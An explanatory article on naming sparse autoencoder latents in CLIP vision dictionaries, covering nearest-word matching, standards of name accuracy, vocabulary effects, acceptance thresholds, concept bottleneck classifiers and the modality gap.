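# Automatic naming of latents in vision dictionaries

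## What is a latent in a vision dictionary, and when is its name right?

A vision model turns an image into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Each vector in the dictionary belongs to one unit of the SAE's hidden layer, called a latent. Ideally, each latent corresponds to something people recognize, such as stripes, fog or a sleeping animal. Training uses no labels, so the latents have index numbers but no names. Researchers have tried to name them automatically by matching a latent's vector to the embeddings of words, by building the dictionary from words, or by showing the images that activate a latent to a multimodal model, a language model that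 accepts images as well as text.

### CLIP's shared space

Much of this work starts from CLIP, because CLIP already puts images and text in one space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both end in a projection that outputs vectors with the same number of entries, so a program can compare them directly.

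During training, the model receives a batch of N image–text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives N² values. The loss raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each image's text from that many candidates.

The similarity here is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It depends only on the angle between them and is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, and −1 for opposite directions. Because training adjusted this quantity, the cosine between an image's embedding and the embedding of the word "bridge" can be used to measure how well the word would caption the image. Radford and colleagues built a classifier this way by embedding every class name and choosing the one closest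 to the image. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labeled photographs, it matched the original ResNet-50 network without using any of the 1.28 million labeled examples that network was trained on.

The loss only ranks texts against one another, so a cosine of 0.25 has no fixed meaning and is informative only relative to other texts' scores. Image and text embeddings also occupy different regions of the space (the modality gap), which complicates comparisons between them.

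### What the autoencoder computes

Vision researchers adopted SAEs from work on language models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used them in *Towards Monosemanticity* because a model's neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each one. An SAE is meant to separate these features. It has many more latents than the embedding has entries, but only a few are active for any one image. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) applied this method to CLIP in *Discover-then-Name*, using 8,192 latents for an embedding with 1,024 entries.

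Write $a$ for the embedding. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b$, takes the dot product of the result with a separate weight vector $w_k$ for each latent $k$, and adds a bias $c_k$. A further step then silences most of the latents. In the original design this is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero:

$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_k \cdot (a - b) + c_k\big)$$

A top-k SAE instead keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Either way, the surviving numbers $z_k$ are the activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's decoder direction $d_k$, usually a vector of length 1, and adds up the results:

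$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_k z_k d_k$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimize a loss with two parts:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction falls from the true embedding. The sum penalizes activation, so a latent stays active only where it reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty. Rao and colleagues found that raising λ gave sparser activations and worse reconstructions. A top-k SAE limits the number of active latents directly and can omit the penalty. The loss doesn't include words or human categories, so any agreement between them and the latents is a by-product.

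Each latent therefore has two vectors. Its encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it then adds to the reconstruction.

An invented example shows why a latent's encoder weights can differ from its decoder direction. Suppose embeddings have two entries and there is no offset or bias. A "boat" latent has the decoder direction (1, 0), and a "water" latent has (0.5, 0.87). An image of empty sea has the embedding (0.5, 0.87). If the boat latent's encoder weights were also (1, 0), their dot product with this embedding would be 0.5, and the latent would fire even though the image has no boat. Encoder weights of (1, −0.58) prevent this, giving 1 for a boat and about 0 for the sea, but their cosine with the decoder direction is only 0.87.

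The gap in a real SAE can be much wider. Neel Nanda replicated the main results of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer language model and found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The figure may differ for CLIP, but the reason the two vectors differ still applies. A name taken from the decoder direction (say, the word whose text embedding lies nearest to it) describes what the latent contributes. Whether it also describes when the latent fires must be checked separately.

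### Why people want names

A dictionary with 8,192 latents has too many to study one at a time, so the people who use it mostly see the names. Rao and colleagues used their dictionary as a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that decides from a layer of named concepts. For photographs of junkyards, the explanations list "corrosion" as the strongest influence, followed by "car" or "tractor", depending on the picture. These explanations would read just as well if the names were wrong, so a reader who trusts the names could accept a false account of the decision.

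People also use latents' names to edit classifiers. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell land birds from water birds on photographs in which every land bird appeared against land and every water bird against water, so the background alone was enough to tell them apart. They let the classifier use five latents per class, then sorted these by their assigned names into bird concepts ("sparrow", "gull") and others ("forest", "beach"). On test images where the background no longer matched the type of bird consistently, keeping only the bird latents raised accuracy from 82.8% to 89.4%. For water birds on land, the worst-performing group, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing the bird latents instead cut overall accuracy to 60.8%. The names were therefore good enough to separate birds from scenery, but this is a fairly coarse test, because a latent that responds to all small birds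 could be named "sparrow" and the edit would work just as well.

### Three standards for a right name

The loosest standard requires only that the name describe the latent's top-activating images, the images in a chosen set on which it is most active. A person can check this quickly by looking at a dozen pictures and judging whether the word fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, describe this as perhaps the most common evaluation. They show that it measures the probability that the concept is present given that the unit is highly active, so images on which the unit is inactive don't affect the result.

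By a stricter standard, a name is right only if someone who knows nothing else about the latent can use it to predict which unseen images will activate the latent. A name that fails this test is a mislabel. A false alarm is an image that fits the name but doesn't activate the latent, and a miss is an image that activates the latent but doesn't fit the name. The images must be unseen because a name will seem more accurate than it is when tested on the images that suggested it.

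The remaining standard concerns effects. The name should identify what changes in the model's output when someone turns the latent up or down.

In an invented example, a latent named "bridge" fires on arched structures of every kind. Its twenty top-activating images all show stone arch bridges, because the arch tends to fill the frame in photographs of bridges. Anyone checking those twenty images would approve the name. A further 1,000 unseen images include 100 arched structures, of which 40 are bridges and 60 are arcades, vaults and church doorways. They also include 20 flat girder bridges with no arch, on which the latent does not fire. In total, 400 of the 1,000 images show a built structure of some sort. The table compares four possible names. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the name and activate the latent, divided by the number that do either or both.

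| Name | Top 20 images that fit | Active images that fit the name | Fitting images that are active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 20 of 20 | 40% | 67% | 33% |
| arch bridge | 20 of 20 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| built structure | 20 of 20 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| arched structure | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The top images cannot tell the four names apart. "Bridge" misses 60 of the 100 images that activate the latent and raises 20 false alarms. The table also shows why a test needs to count both kinds of error, since "built structure" has no misses and "arch bridge" has no false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same point with a unit that responds to pets. "Animal" covers every image that activates it, every "dog" image activates it, and only a measure like overlap picks out "pet". (Their "recall" is the share of active images that fit the name, which is not how every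 reader will take the word.)

A latent's name can look more accurate than it is when checked only against the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues measured this in a language model, using a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. Arabic made up 98% of the text where the latent was strongly active, 25% where it was barely active, and 81% over all activations. The latent also did not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired instead. "Arabic script" is still a good name for it, but when several latents divide one concept among them, even a good name can wrongly predict that a latent will fire.

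Language models also provide evidence that a feature's effects can differ from its triggers. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business competition and, when amplified, makes the model write about war. Each is only part of the description, and together they suggest phrases such as "trade war". Across several models, descriptions based on activating inputs were generally better at predicting what triggers a feature and worse at predicting how it affects the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple property of the input explains when it activates. *From Input to Output* (2026) requires a description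 to predict both trigger and effect, and uses an agent to revise it according to which of its scores fail.

CLIP's image encoder outputs a vector, so the effect of a latent depends on what uses that embedding next. If a later stage uses the reconstruction, turning up a latent moves the reconstruction along the latent's decoder direction, and there is some reason to think that a name that fits this direction also describes the effect. The bottleneck classifier of Rao and colleagues takes the activations as input instead of the reconstruction, so a latent's effect there depends on its encoder weights and the classifier's weights, although its name comes from the decoder.

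### Bad names and latents that no name fits

A prediction may fail because of the name or because of the latent. In the invented "bridge" example, the name is wrong, and changing it to "arched structure" fixes the problem. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case from a language model, in which a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was described as "belt". In vision, *Discover-then-name* (Mahajan, 2026), a short account of the CLIP work, shows two latents that were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary, the fixed list from which names come, gave each latent its own name.

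A polysemantic latent is harder to name. If it fires on cat faces and car fronts, "cat" and "car" each miss a large share of its images, and a word broad enough to cover both will also cover many images on which the latent doesn't fire. "Cat faces or car fronts" would predict it well. Puri and colleagues accept such descriptions if they list everything the feature responds to. Whether a latent counts as nameable therefore depends partly on what the naming method is allowed to output, and a method limited to single words will fail on latents that a sentence could describe. Some latents may also fire on images that have nothing in common that a person could put into words, at any length.

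In practice, we tell these cases apart by trying more names. If one predicts activation well, the latent is not the problem. Repeated failures are weaker evidence against the latent, because the right phrase may not have been tried. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, faced this difficulty when they tested 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and image set. In all 27, the SAE reconstructed the embeddings well, accounting for at least 89% of the variance. But when a language model wrote a description of each latent from captions of image patches and then used it to predict the latent's activations, the average correlation with the true values never exceeded 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions discard visual detail, and they could not say how much of the low correlation was due to the latents and how much to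 the descriptions.

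## How does matching a latent's direction to text embeddings give it a name?

Because CLIP puts images and text in one space, a program can compare a latent's decoder direction with the embedding of any word. In 2024, Rao and colleagues embedded a long list of words and gave each latent the word whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to its decoder direction. The method needs no labeled images or language model. With 8,192 latents and 20,000 words, it requires about 164 million cosine similarities, which a modern computer can calculate quickly.

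### From photographs to names

Rao and colleagues started by running CLIP's image encoder over the pictures in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned pictures from the web, ignoring the captions. They kept the encoder's output after pooling, which merges information from all parts of an image into one vector. In the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, this vector has 1,024 entries.

They then trained SAEs with two, four and eight times as many latents as entries, using five different strengths of sparsity penalty. They compared the SAEs by how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet pictures by the nearest class name when using the reconstructions. This test rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't measure how easy the latents are to name. The SAE they selected had 8,192 latents and the weakest of the five penalties.

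For the vocabulary they took the 20,000 most frequent English words and passed each one through CLIP's text encoder. Write $V$ for the vocabulary, $T(v)$ for the text embedding of word $v$, and $d_k$ for the decoder direction of latent $k$. The naming rule is then:

$$\text{name}(k) = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos\big(d_k, T(v)\big)$$

Here "arg max" means the word with the largest cosine. The published formula misprints this as "arg min", which would choose the word least similar to the latent. A caption in the same paper describes the rule as choosing the highest cosine similarity, and Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, print it with "arg max".

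If an image activated only one latent, its reconstruction would be a multiple of that latent's direction $d_k$, ignoring the SAE's offset. We can therefore treat $d_k$ as the embedding of an imaginary picture that contains a single concept. CLIP's training brings pictures close to their captions, so the word nearest to $d_k$ ought to be a good caption for that picture. Rao and colleagues call it surprising that the SAE's directions line up with words at all.

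As an invented example, suppose embeddings have two entries, the latent's decoder direction is (0.80, 0.60), and the vocabulary has three words.

| Word | Text embedding | Cosine with the latent's direction |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | (0.90, 0.44) | 0.98 |
| lisbon | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| banana | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.35 |

The vectors all have a length of about 1, so each cosine is the dot product. For "bridge" this is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.44, or 0.98, and the latent gets that name. If "bridge" is deleted from the vocabulary, the latent still fires on exactly the same images, but its name becomes "lisbon" and the alignment score barely drops. If "lisbon" is deleted as well, the name becomes "banana", because the rule always picks a word from the vocabulary, even when none of them fits.

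Rao and colleagues illustrate their results with names such as "turquoise", "striped", "fog", "sunglasses" and "asleep". The top-activating images for "asleep" come from four datasets and show different species sleeping, so the latent doesn't seem to be tied to one kind of animal. These examples were chosen from latents with high alignment scores, so they show how the method performs when the vocabulary contains a close match.

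Some of the other names they print fit less well. In the dictionary for ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model they used, a latent named "bros" is most active on pictures of two people, two dogs, two rats or two cats. Someone who knew only the name probably wouldn't expect rats. In the ResNet-50 dictionary, the images for "column" include a rocket and an underwater animal, both long and narrow. In the dictionary for another CLIP model, ViT-B/16, the images for "pupil" include eyes, an ophthalmologist's office, sunflowers and a wheel.

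Rao and colleagues point out that a small dataset may contain nothing closer to an eye than a sunflower, and they take such images as evidence that the latent responds to a coherent visual feature. They may well be right, but that doesn't make the name accurate. If the feature is something like a round shape with a distinct center, many of the images that activate the latent won't fit the name "pupil".

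### Why the directions must lie in the shared space

The method works only for a dictionary trained on CLIP's final output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes the image encoder's last step as a matrix that projects the encoder's inner vector into the space shared by images and texts. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that CLIP's training compares images with texts only after this step.

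An SAE trained on a middle layer produces directions with as many entries as that layer. In ViT-B/16, the middle layers have 768 entries and the shared space has 512, so the cosine between a middle-layer direction and a word's embedding isn't defined.

Even if a middle layer's vectors had as many entries as the word embeddings, the cosines between the layer's directions and those embeddings would carry no information about what the directions mean. Shuffling the layer's entries and rearranging the weights around it to match would change all the cosines but leave CLIP's output the same for every image. Multiplying an inner direction by the final projection gives a vector of the right size, but it skips the layers in between, whose effect on a direction depends on the rest of the image.

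This rules out many existing dictionaries. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) notes that most SAEs for CLIP use the image encoder's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to, and so lose the connection to text. The method also can't name latents in models without a text encoder, which De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) list as a main limitation in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. A hospital's own classifier for skin lesions, for example, has no text embeddings in its space to match against.

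The rule extends to parts of an image. Wittenmayer and colleagues train their SAE on vectors for individual patches (small squares of the image) instead of one pooled vector. They take these vectors from CLIP's final layer and smooth them so that patches showing similar things get similar vectors. The smoothed vectors stay close enough to CLIP's text embeddings for the same matching to work, and each name also has a map of where in the image the latent is active.

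### How the vocabulary shapes the names

The two latents both named "bridges" come from an experiment in which Rao and colleagues changed the vocabulary. They picked pairs of latents with the same name but different images, then either added a precise phrase for each latent or deleted the original word.

| What the images show | Original name | After adding a precise phrase | After deleting the original word |
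|---|---|---|---|
| Arch bridges | bridges | arch bridge | prague |
| Suspension bridges | bridges | suspension bridge | lisbon |
| Christmas trees | tree | christmas tree | ornaments |
| Trees in fields | tree | tree in field | branches |

The replacements in the last column are wrong in a consistent way, since the nearest remaining word is often associated with the concept but doesn't describe it. Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge, as Rao and colleagues note, and ornaments hang on Christmas trees. This happens because CLIP learned from captions, which name places and accompanying objects as readily as the main thing in the picture.

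Mistakes of this kind are easy to overlook. If the explanation for a photograph of a suspension bridge lists "lisbon", a reader may conclude that the model recognized the city. A reader who used that name to predict when the latent activates would wrongly include trams and tiled houses and miss suspension bridges outside Lisbon.

The experiment also shows that the directions hold more detail than the original names did. The two "bridges" latents already had different directions, and the matching could distinguish them once the vocabulary included suitable phrases. But the researchers chose these pairs and added phrases to suit them, which requires knowing what each latent responds to. The method was meant to avoid having to learn this for thousands of latents. The researchers don't report how many of the 8,192 names would improve with a better vocabulary, or whether the new names predict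 activation on unseen images.

Rao and colleagues expected that a larger vocabulary would improve the names considerably. Adding words can raise the alignment scores but never lower them, because the rule picks the word with the highest cosine. A higher score from a larger vocabulary therefore isn't evidence that the names are better. For example, a newly added city could score higher than an accurate word and replace it, which would raise the score but make the name worse.

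Wittenmayer and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the earlier study, criticize its vocabulary as limited and its names as imprecise. They use a larger, more detailed vocabulary and refine the names by recording which latents are active together. For example, a latent that fires almost only when a "turtle" latent does is treated as a part or a special kind of turtle. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a multimodal model to summarize each latent's top-activating images instead of matching latents to text, even though its SAE is trained on CLIP.

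### How close does a word have to be?

The rule always returns a word, so users need a way to reject poor matches. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed three conditions. The alignment score must be above 0.42 and more than twice the score of the second-best word. Each latent also keeps only its best word, because the vocabulary has many near-duplicates such as "bird" and "birdie".

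They trained several kinds of SAE, including their own hierarchical SAE, on the output of CLIP ViT-L/14, again using CC3M. During training, the hierarchical SAE reconstructs each embedding several times, first from only the 64 most active latents, then from 128, and so on up to all of them. This pushes the most active latents to carry the broad content of the image. "Reverse weighting" gives more weight to reconstructions that use fewer latents. The vocabulary was the most frequent single words in a large set of web captions, taken from work that builds dictionaries out of words. The table shows how many of the 6,144 latents in each SAE passed all three conditions.

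| SAE | Variance lost in reconstruction | Latents passing | Share of 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weak penalty (λ = 0.001) | 0.2% | 8 | 0.1% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty (λ = 0.003) | 0.4% | 29 | 0.5% |
| Top-k, k = 256 | 1.1% | 134 | 2.2% |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 17.2% | 238 | 3.9% |
| Hierarchical, equal weighting | 0.2% | 125 | 2.0% |
| Hierarchical, reverse weighting | 0.7% | 140 | 2.3% |

In every SAE, at least 96% of the latents had no accepted name. Larger dictionaries didn't help much. When Zaigrajew and colleagues quadrupled the size of the hierarchical SAE with reverse weighting to 24,576 latents, the number with accepted names fell from 140 to 121.

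Among the ReLU and top-k SAEs in the table, the sparser ones had more accepted names and worse reconstructions. Zaigrajew and colleagues see this as evidence that sparsity makes latents specialize. The hierarchical SAEs are a partial exception, since they reconstruct almost as well as the ReLU ones and have several times as many accepted names. If the same trade-off holds for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Rao and colleagues may have made naming harder by choosing the SAE with the weakest sparsity penalty.

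Their paper also reports that about 10% pass for top-k SAEs and 1–3% for the others, out of "37,445 neurons", which doesn't fit an SAE with 6,144 latents. Several of the percentages match the number of cases above 0.42 divided by 37,445, so that figure may be the number of words in the vocabulary. Either way, the 10% is not the share of latents that passed all three conditions.

The low counts probably understate how many latents have a suitable word, because the rule about the second-best word can reject good names. In the invented example, "bridge" scores 0.98 and "lisbon" 0.96, a ratio of 1.02, so the rule would reject "bridge". That seems sensible, as the latent might belong to either. But the rule would also reject "bridge" if the second-best word were "bridges" with a similar score, even though "bridge" would be a good name. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that their vocabulary contains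 "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and say that such duplicates prevent definite conclusions about how many concepts the SAEs learned.

The threshold of 0.42 also needs care, because it depends on whether the SAE's offset $b$ is subtracted from the text embeddings, as it is from image embeddings before encoding. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, even the best scores reached only about 0.15 to 0.2, so nothing would have passed. When they didn't, latents that had scored about 0.2 scored about 0.5. For more than 95% of the words, the best-matching latent was the same either way, so the choice changed the level of the scores far more than their order. They decided not to subtract the offset after judging the matches by eye. A threshold found this way for one SAE can't simply be copied to another.

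There is some evidence that the names that passed fit their latents. A latent named "smile", with an alignment score of 0.59, is most active on pictures of people smiling. Because text embeddings lie in the same space, Zaigrajew and colleagues could also feed captions to the SAE, and the captions that activated the latent most were about smiling too, for example "portrait of a smiling boy". One of the eight captions they print describes a football player who has signed a contract as "all smiles", so the latent also responds to the figure of speech. These examples cover only the strongest activations, so they don't show whether there are smiling faces that fail to activate the latent.

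They also tested the effects of turning up named latents. For a picture of an Irish police vehicle, the second most similar image in the collection showed a British one. After they turned up the latent named "germany" and converted the result back into an embedding, the second most similar image showed a German police vehicle. In a classifier that labels faces as male or female, turning up "bearded" moved the output toward male and turning up "blonde" moved it toward female. The method should do well on this kind of test because the names came from the decoder directions.

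The accepted names cover few of the strongest activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues looked for cases in ImageNet's validation images where a latent's activation exceeded 15, which is very high for these SAEs. In the top-k SAE with k = 32, only 6 of the 113 such cases involved a latent with an accepted name. In the hierarchical SAE with reverse weighting, 8 of 21 did. The researchers suggest that the very strong latents in the sparsest SAEs represent complex features that no entry in a list of single words describes well.

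### A classifier that never reads the names

Rao and colleagues built a CBM on their named latents. For each class $r$, a linear classifier multiplies the activation $z_k$ of every latent by a weight $W_{r,k}$ and adds up the results:

$$s_r = \sum_k W_{r,k}\, z_k$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. During training, a penalty keeps most weights small so that the explanations stay short. All four datasets share one dictionary, and only the weights differ.

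The table gives the accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16. A linear probe is the same kind of classifier trained directly on the embeddings. The earlier CBMs use lists of concepts made for each task.

| Method | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2% | 55.1% | 96.2% | 83.1% |
| CBM on named latents | 79.5% | 55.1% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| Best earlier CBM in the comparison | 79.3% | 52.6% | 95.7% | 81.2% |
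| Nearest class name, no training | 68.6% | 41.2% | 91.6% | 68.7% |

The CBM loses at most one percentage point against the linear probe, so the activations keep almost everything a classifier needs from the embedding. But the accuracy is not evidence that the names are right, because the formula for $s_r$ doesn't use them. Shuffling the latents' names at random would change the explanations but leave every score and accuracy in the table the same. For example, the classifier's explanation for a junkyard might change from "corrosion" to "infant", while its accuracy on Places365 stayed at 55.1%.

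The choice of words makes little difference to accuracy even in CBMs that use words to build the concept layer. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random words gave about the same accuracy as concepts chosen by people or language models. This happens when there are at least roughly half as many concepts as the embedding has entries. The classifier can then recover the original embedding from the concept values and use that, whatever the concepts are called. The dictionary for ResNet-50 is well above this threshold, with eight times as many latents as the embedding has entries.

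To limit this effect, De Santis and colleagues compare classifiers that rely on equally few concepts. They count how many concepts it takes, on average, to account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score, ignoring their signs. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, the method of Rao and colleagues reached 60.2% when this number was held to five, and 70.0% when averaged over limits between 5 and 30. So a good part of the 79.5% seems to depend on many small contributions that a list of the top five names would leave out.

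Rao and colleagues had reached a more favorable conclusion, that a classifier could use very few concepts per decision with a small loss of accuracy. They counted the concepts needed to reach 90% of the final score, in which positive and negative contributions partly cancel. The other group counted the concepts needed to reach 95% of the total absolute size of the contributions. In an invented example, contributions of 6, 1, 1, 1 and −3 add up to 6, so the largest alone reaches 90% of the score. Their absolute sizes add up to 12, and it takes all five to reach 95% of that. The stricter second count is the better guide to whether a short explanation is complete, because a concept that lowers a score is also part of the decision.

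Some of the explanations suggest that certain latents are misnamed. In a photograph of a lagoon that the classifier took for a lake, the strongest concept was "canoeing", although nobody in the picture is canoeing. An indoor bus station that it took for an airport terminal activated "plane". Rao and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned false associations, because its training images often show canoes on lakes. But the "canoeing" latent may just respond to calm water with trees around it, in which case the name is wrong and CLIP made no error. The photograph fits both accounts, so deciding between them would require testing how the latent responds to canoes away from lakes and to lakes without canoes.

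### Editing a classifier by name

Apart from a user study and a small comparison with annotated attributes, the only measurement Rao and colleagues report that depends on the names is the edit of their classifier for land birds and water birds, which they trained on a dataset called Waterbirds. These are the ten names they sorted by hand:

| Class | Bird concepts | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | sparrow, parrot, crow | forest, clic |
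| Water bird | gull, ducks | landing, beach, canoeing |

The results for the separate groups of test images show where the overall rise from 82.8% to 89.4% came from.

| Test images | Before the edit | Only bird concepts | Bird concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Land birds on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Water birds on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
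| Water birds on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |

With the bird concepts removed, the classifier still did well when the background matched the bird, but it was wrong on more than 70% of the images where the background didn't match. A classifier that relies mostly on the background would behave this way, which is consistent with names like "forest" and "beach". With only the bird concepts, accuracy fell by about two percentage points on matching backgrounds and rose by about 14 to 15 on the others. If the names had been shuffled, using them to sort the latents by hand would have mixed bird latents with background latents, and neither result would be likely.

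However, the edit doesn't show whether each bird name is correct. Rao and colleagues observe that the bird names are examples of a type of bird, and attribute this to CC3M and the vocabulary, neither of which is very detailed about birds. "Landing" is harder to judge. If it means a jetty, it describes the background, but if it means a bird coming down on water, it describes the bird at least as much as the scene.

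Another latent was named "clic", which isn't an ordinary English word and doesn't describe what the latent responds to. It is among the other concepts because it isn't the name of a bird. The latent had one of the five largest weights for land birds, so the classifier relied on it, and it may well respond to something in the background. But Rao and colleagues removed it together with four others and report only the combined effect. If it responded to some feature of the birds, removing it would have lowered accuracy, and the gain from removing the other four could have hidden the drop.

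## Why can the nearest word be the wrong one?

The matching rule can give a latent a poor name even when CLIP and the SAE both work well. Sometimes the cause is the text embeddings or the vocabulary. In other cases the word fits the decoder direction, but the direction poorly predicts which images activate the latent.

### Images and texts lie apart

CLIP's loss only ranks texts against one another, so an image can lie far from even its own caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described this separation, known as the modality gap, in *Mind the Gap*. Researchers usually measure it by scaling all embeddings to length 1 and taking the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. *Cross the Gap* (2025) reports a distance of 0.82 for two sizes of CLIP on a set of captioned photographs.

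The gap can make the naming rule pick the wrong word because text embeddings share a large component unrelated to any one word's meaning. In an invented example, the first two entries of each vector encode meaning and the third is large for every text. The latent's decoder direction is (0.20, 0, 0.98).

| Word | Text embedding | Cosine with the direction | Cosine without the third entry |
|---|---|---|---|
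| Right word | (0.60, 0, 0.80) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Generic word | (0.30, 0.30, 0.91) | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The generic word scores higher because it has more of the shared component. The third entries add 0.89 to its score and 0.78 to the right word's, and this difference of 0.11 outweighs the right word's lead of 0.06 on meaning. This can happen only if the decoder direction also contains much of the shared component. Many directions may contain little of it, because an SAE's offset can absorb what all images have in common.

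In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) report that Liang and colleagues attributed the gap partly to the encoders' random starting weights, which place images and texts in separate narrow cones that training then fails to merge. To test whether the gap requires different starting points, Mager and colleagues trained two encoders with the same design and identical starting weights. Both encoders saw altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no difference between images and text either.

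A gap still appeared, but only when the temperature was low. The loss divides the similarities by the temperature before comparing them, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. At 0.01, the two encoders' average outputs were 0.75 apart, and a linear classifier always identified which encoder had produced a vector. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was roughly 0.07 and the classifier did no better than chance. CLIP adjusts its temperature during training and ends at 0.01.

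The proposed explanation starts from images for which some wrong text scores higher than the right one. At a low temperature $\tau$, the loss for such an image is approximately

$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{\tau}$$

where the two values of $s$ are the similarities of the highest-scoring wrong text and the right text. With similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.01, the loss is 5. Training can lower it by correcting the order, but it can also squeeze all the similarities together. If the difference shrinks to 0.025, the loss falls to 2.5 while the wrong text stays ahead. When all texts are about equally similar to an image, they form a tight cluster some distance away from it.

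### Does closing the gap repair the names?

One remedy is to retrain CLIP. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned it on captioned photographs and found that raising the temperature to 0.70 almost closed the gap but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 51.9% to 15.5%. A better method was to make the loss compare images with a few other images, and texts with a few other texts, as well as images with texts. This reduced the distance between the averages from 0.88 to 0.12 and raised ImageNet accuracy to 54.0%. Both changes alter the embeddings, so they require a new SAE and can't repair the names in an existing dictionary.

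A simpler remedy is centring, which subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every text embedding. SpLiCE, a method that builds its dictionary from words, uses it. But centring the words may do little to improve the naming of latents. Subtracting the average text embedding changes every word's dot product with a given decoder direction by the same amount, so the order of the words can change only when the program rescales their embeddings to length 1. In the invented example, if the average text embedding is (0, 0, 0.85), the generic word still scores higher than the right word after centring, at 0.28 against 0.12. The right word scores higher only if the program also removes the shared component from the latent's direction.

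When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's offset from the text embeddings, nearly every word kept the same best latent, which also suggests that the subtraction has a small effect. But the naming rule assigns the best word to each latent, so the share of names that would change could be different.

Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, tested what happens when images and texts are simply moved toward each other. They classified images from ten datasets by the nearest class name. Write $g$ for the average image minus the average text. They replaced each image $x$ with $x - \alpha g$ and each text $t$ with $t + \alpha g$, which changes their dot product to

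$$x \cdot t + \alpha\, x \cdot g - \alpha\, g \cdot t - \alpha^2 \|g\|^2$$

For a given image, the second and last terms are the same for every text. The third depends on the text but not on the image, so the shift gives each class name a fixed bonus or penalty.

A small shift improved accuracy, but a larger one reduced it. In the worst setting, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong and 5,238 wrong ones became correct. On average across the datasets, 67% of the newly wrong predictions went to five class names. Predictions were most concentrated at $\alpha = 0.5$, the value that makes the two averages coincide before rescaling. Subtracting the bonus recovered part of the lost accuracy in most datasets, which is good evidence that the bonus contributed to the errors.

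Sato and colleagues also tried centring images and texts separately. This made the results almost independent of $\alpha$, but it also changed the starting accuracy by an amount that varied with the dataset. They don't recommend it as a practical fix. Their experiments used class names and images rather than latents, so whether centring improves latents' names still needs a direct test.

A smaller modality gap doesn't by itself show that images and texts are better matched. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that the average image and text embeddings can coincide while individual images remain poorly aligned with their own texts. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as either encoder grew, but classification accuracy didn't follow the same pattern.

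### Words that lie near everything

A hub is a vector that is among the nearest neighbors of a disproportionate number of other vectors. Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions, and Sato and colleagues cite earlier work that found them when matching images to class names and words to their translations. If a word's vector in the vocabulary were a hub, that word would become the name of many unrelated latents.

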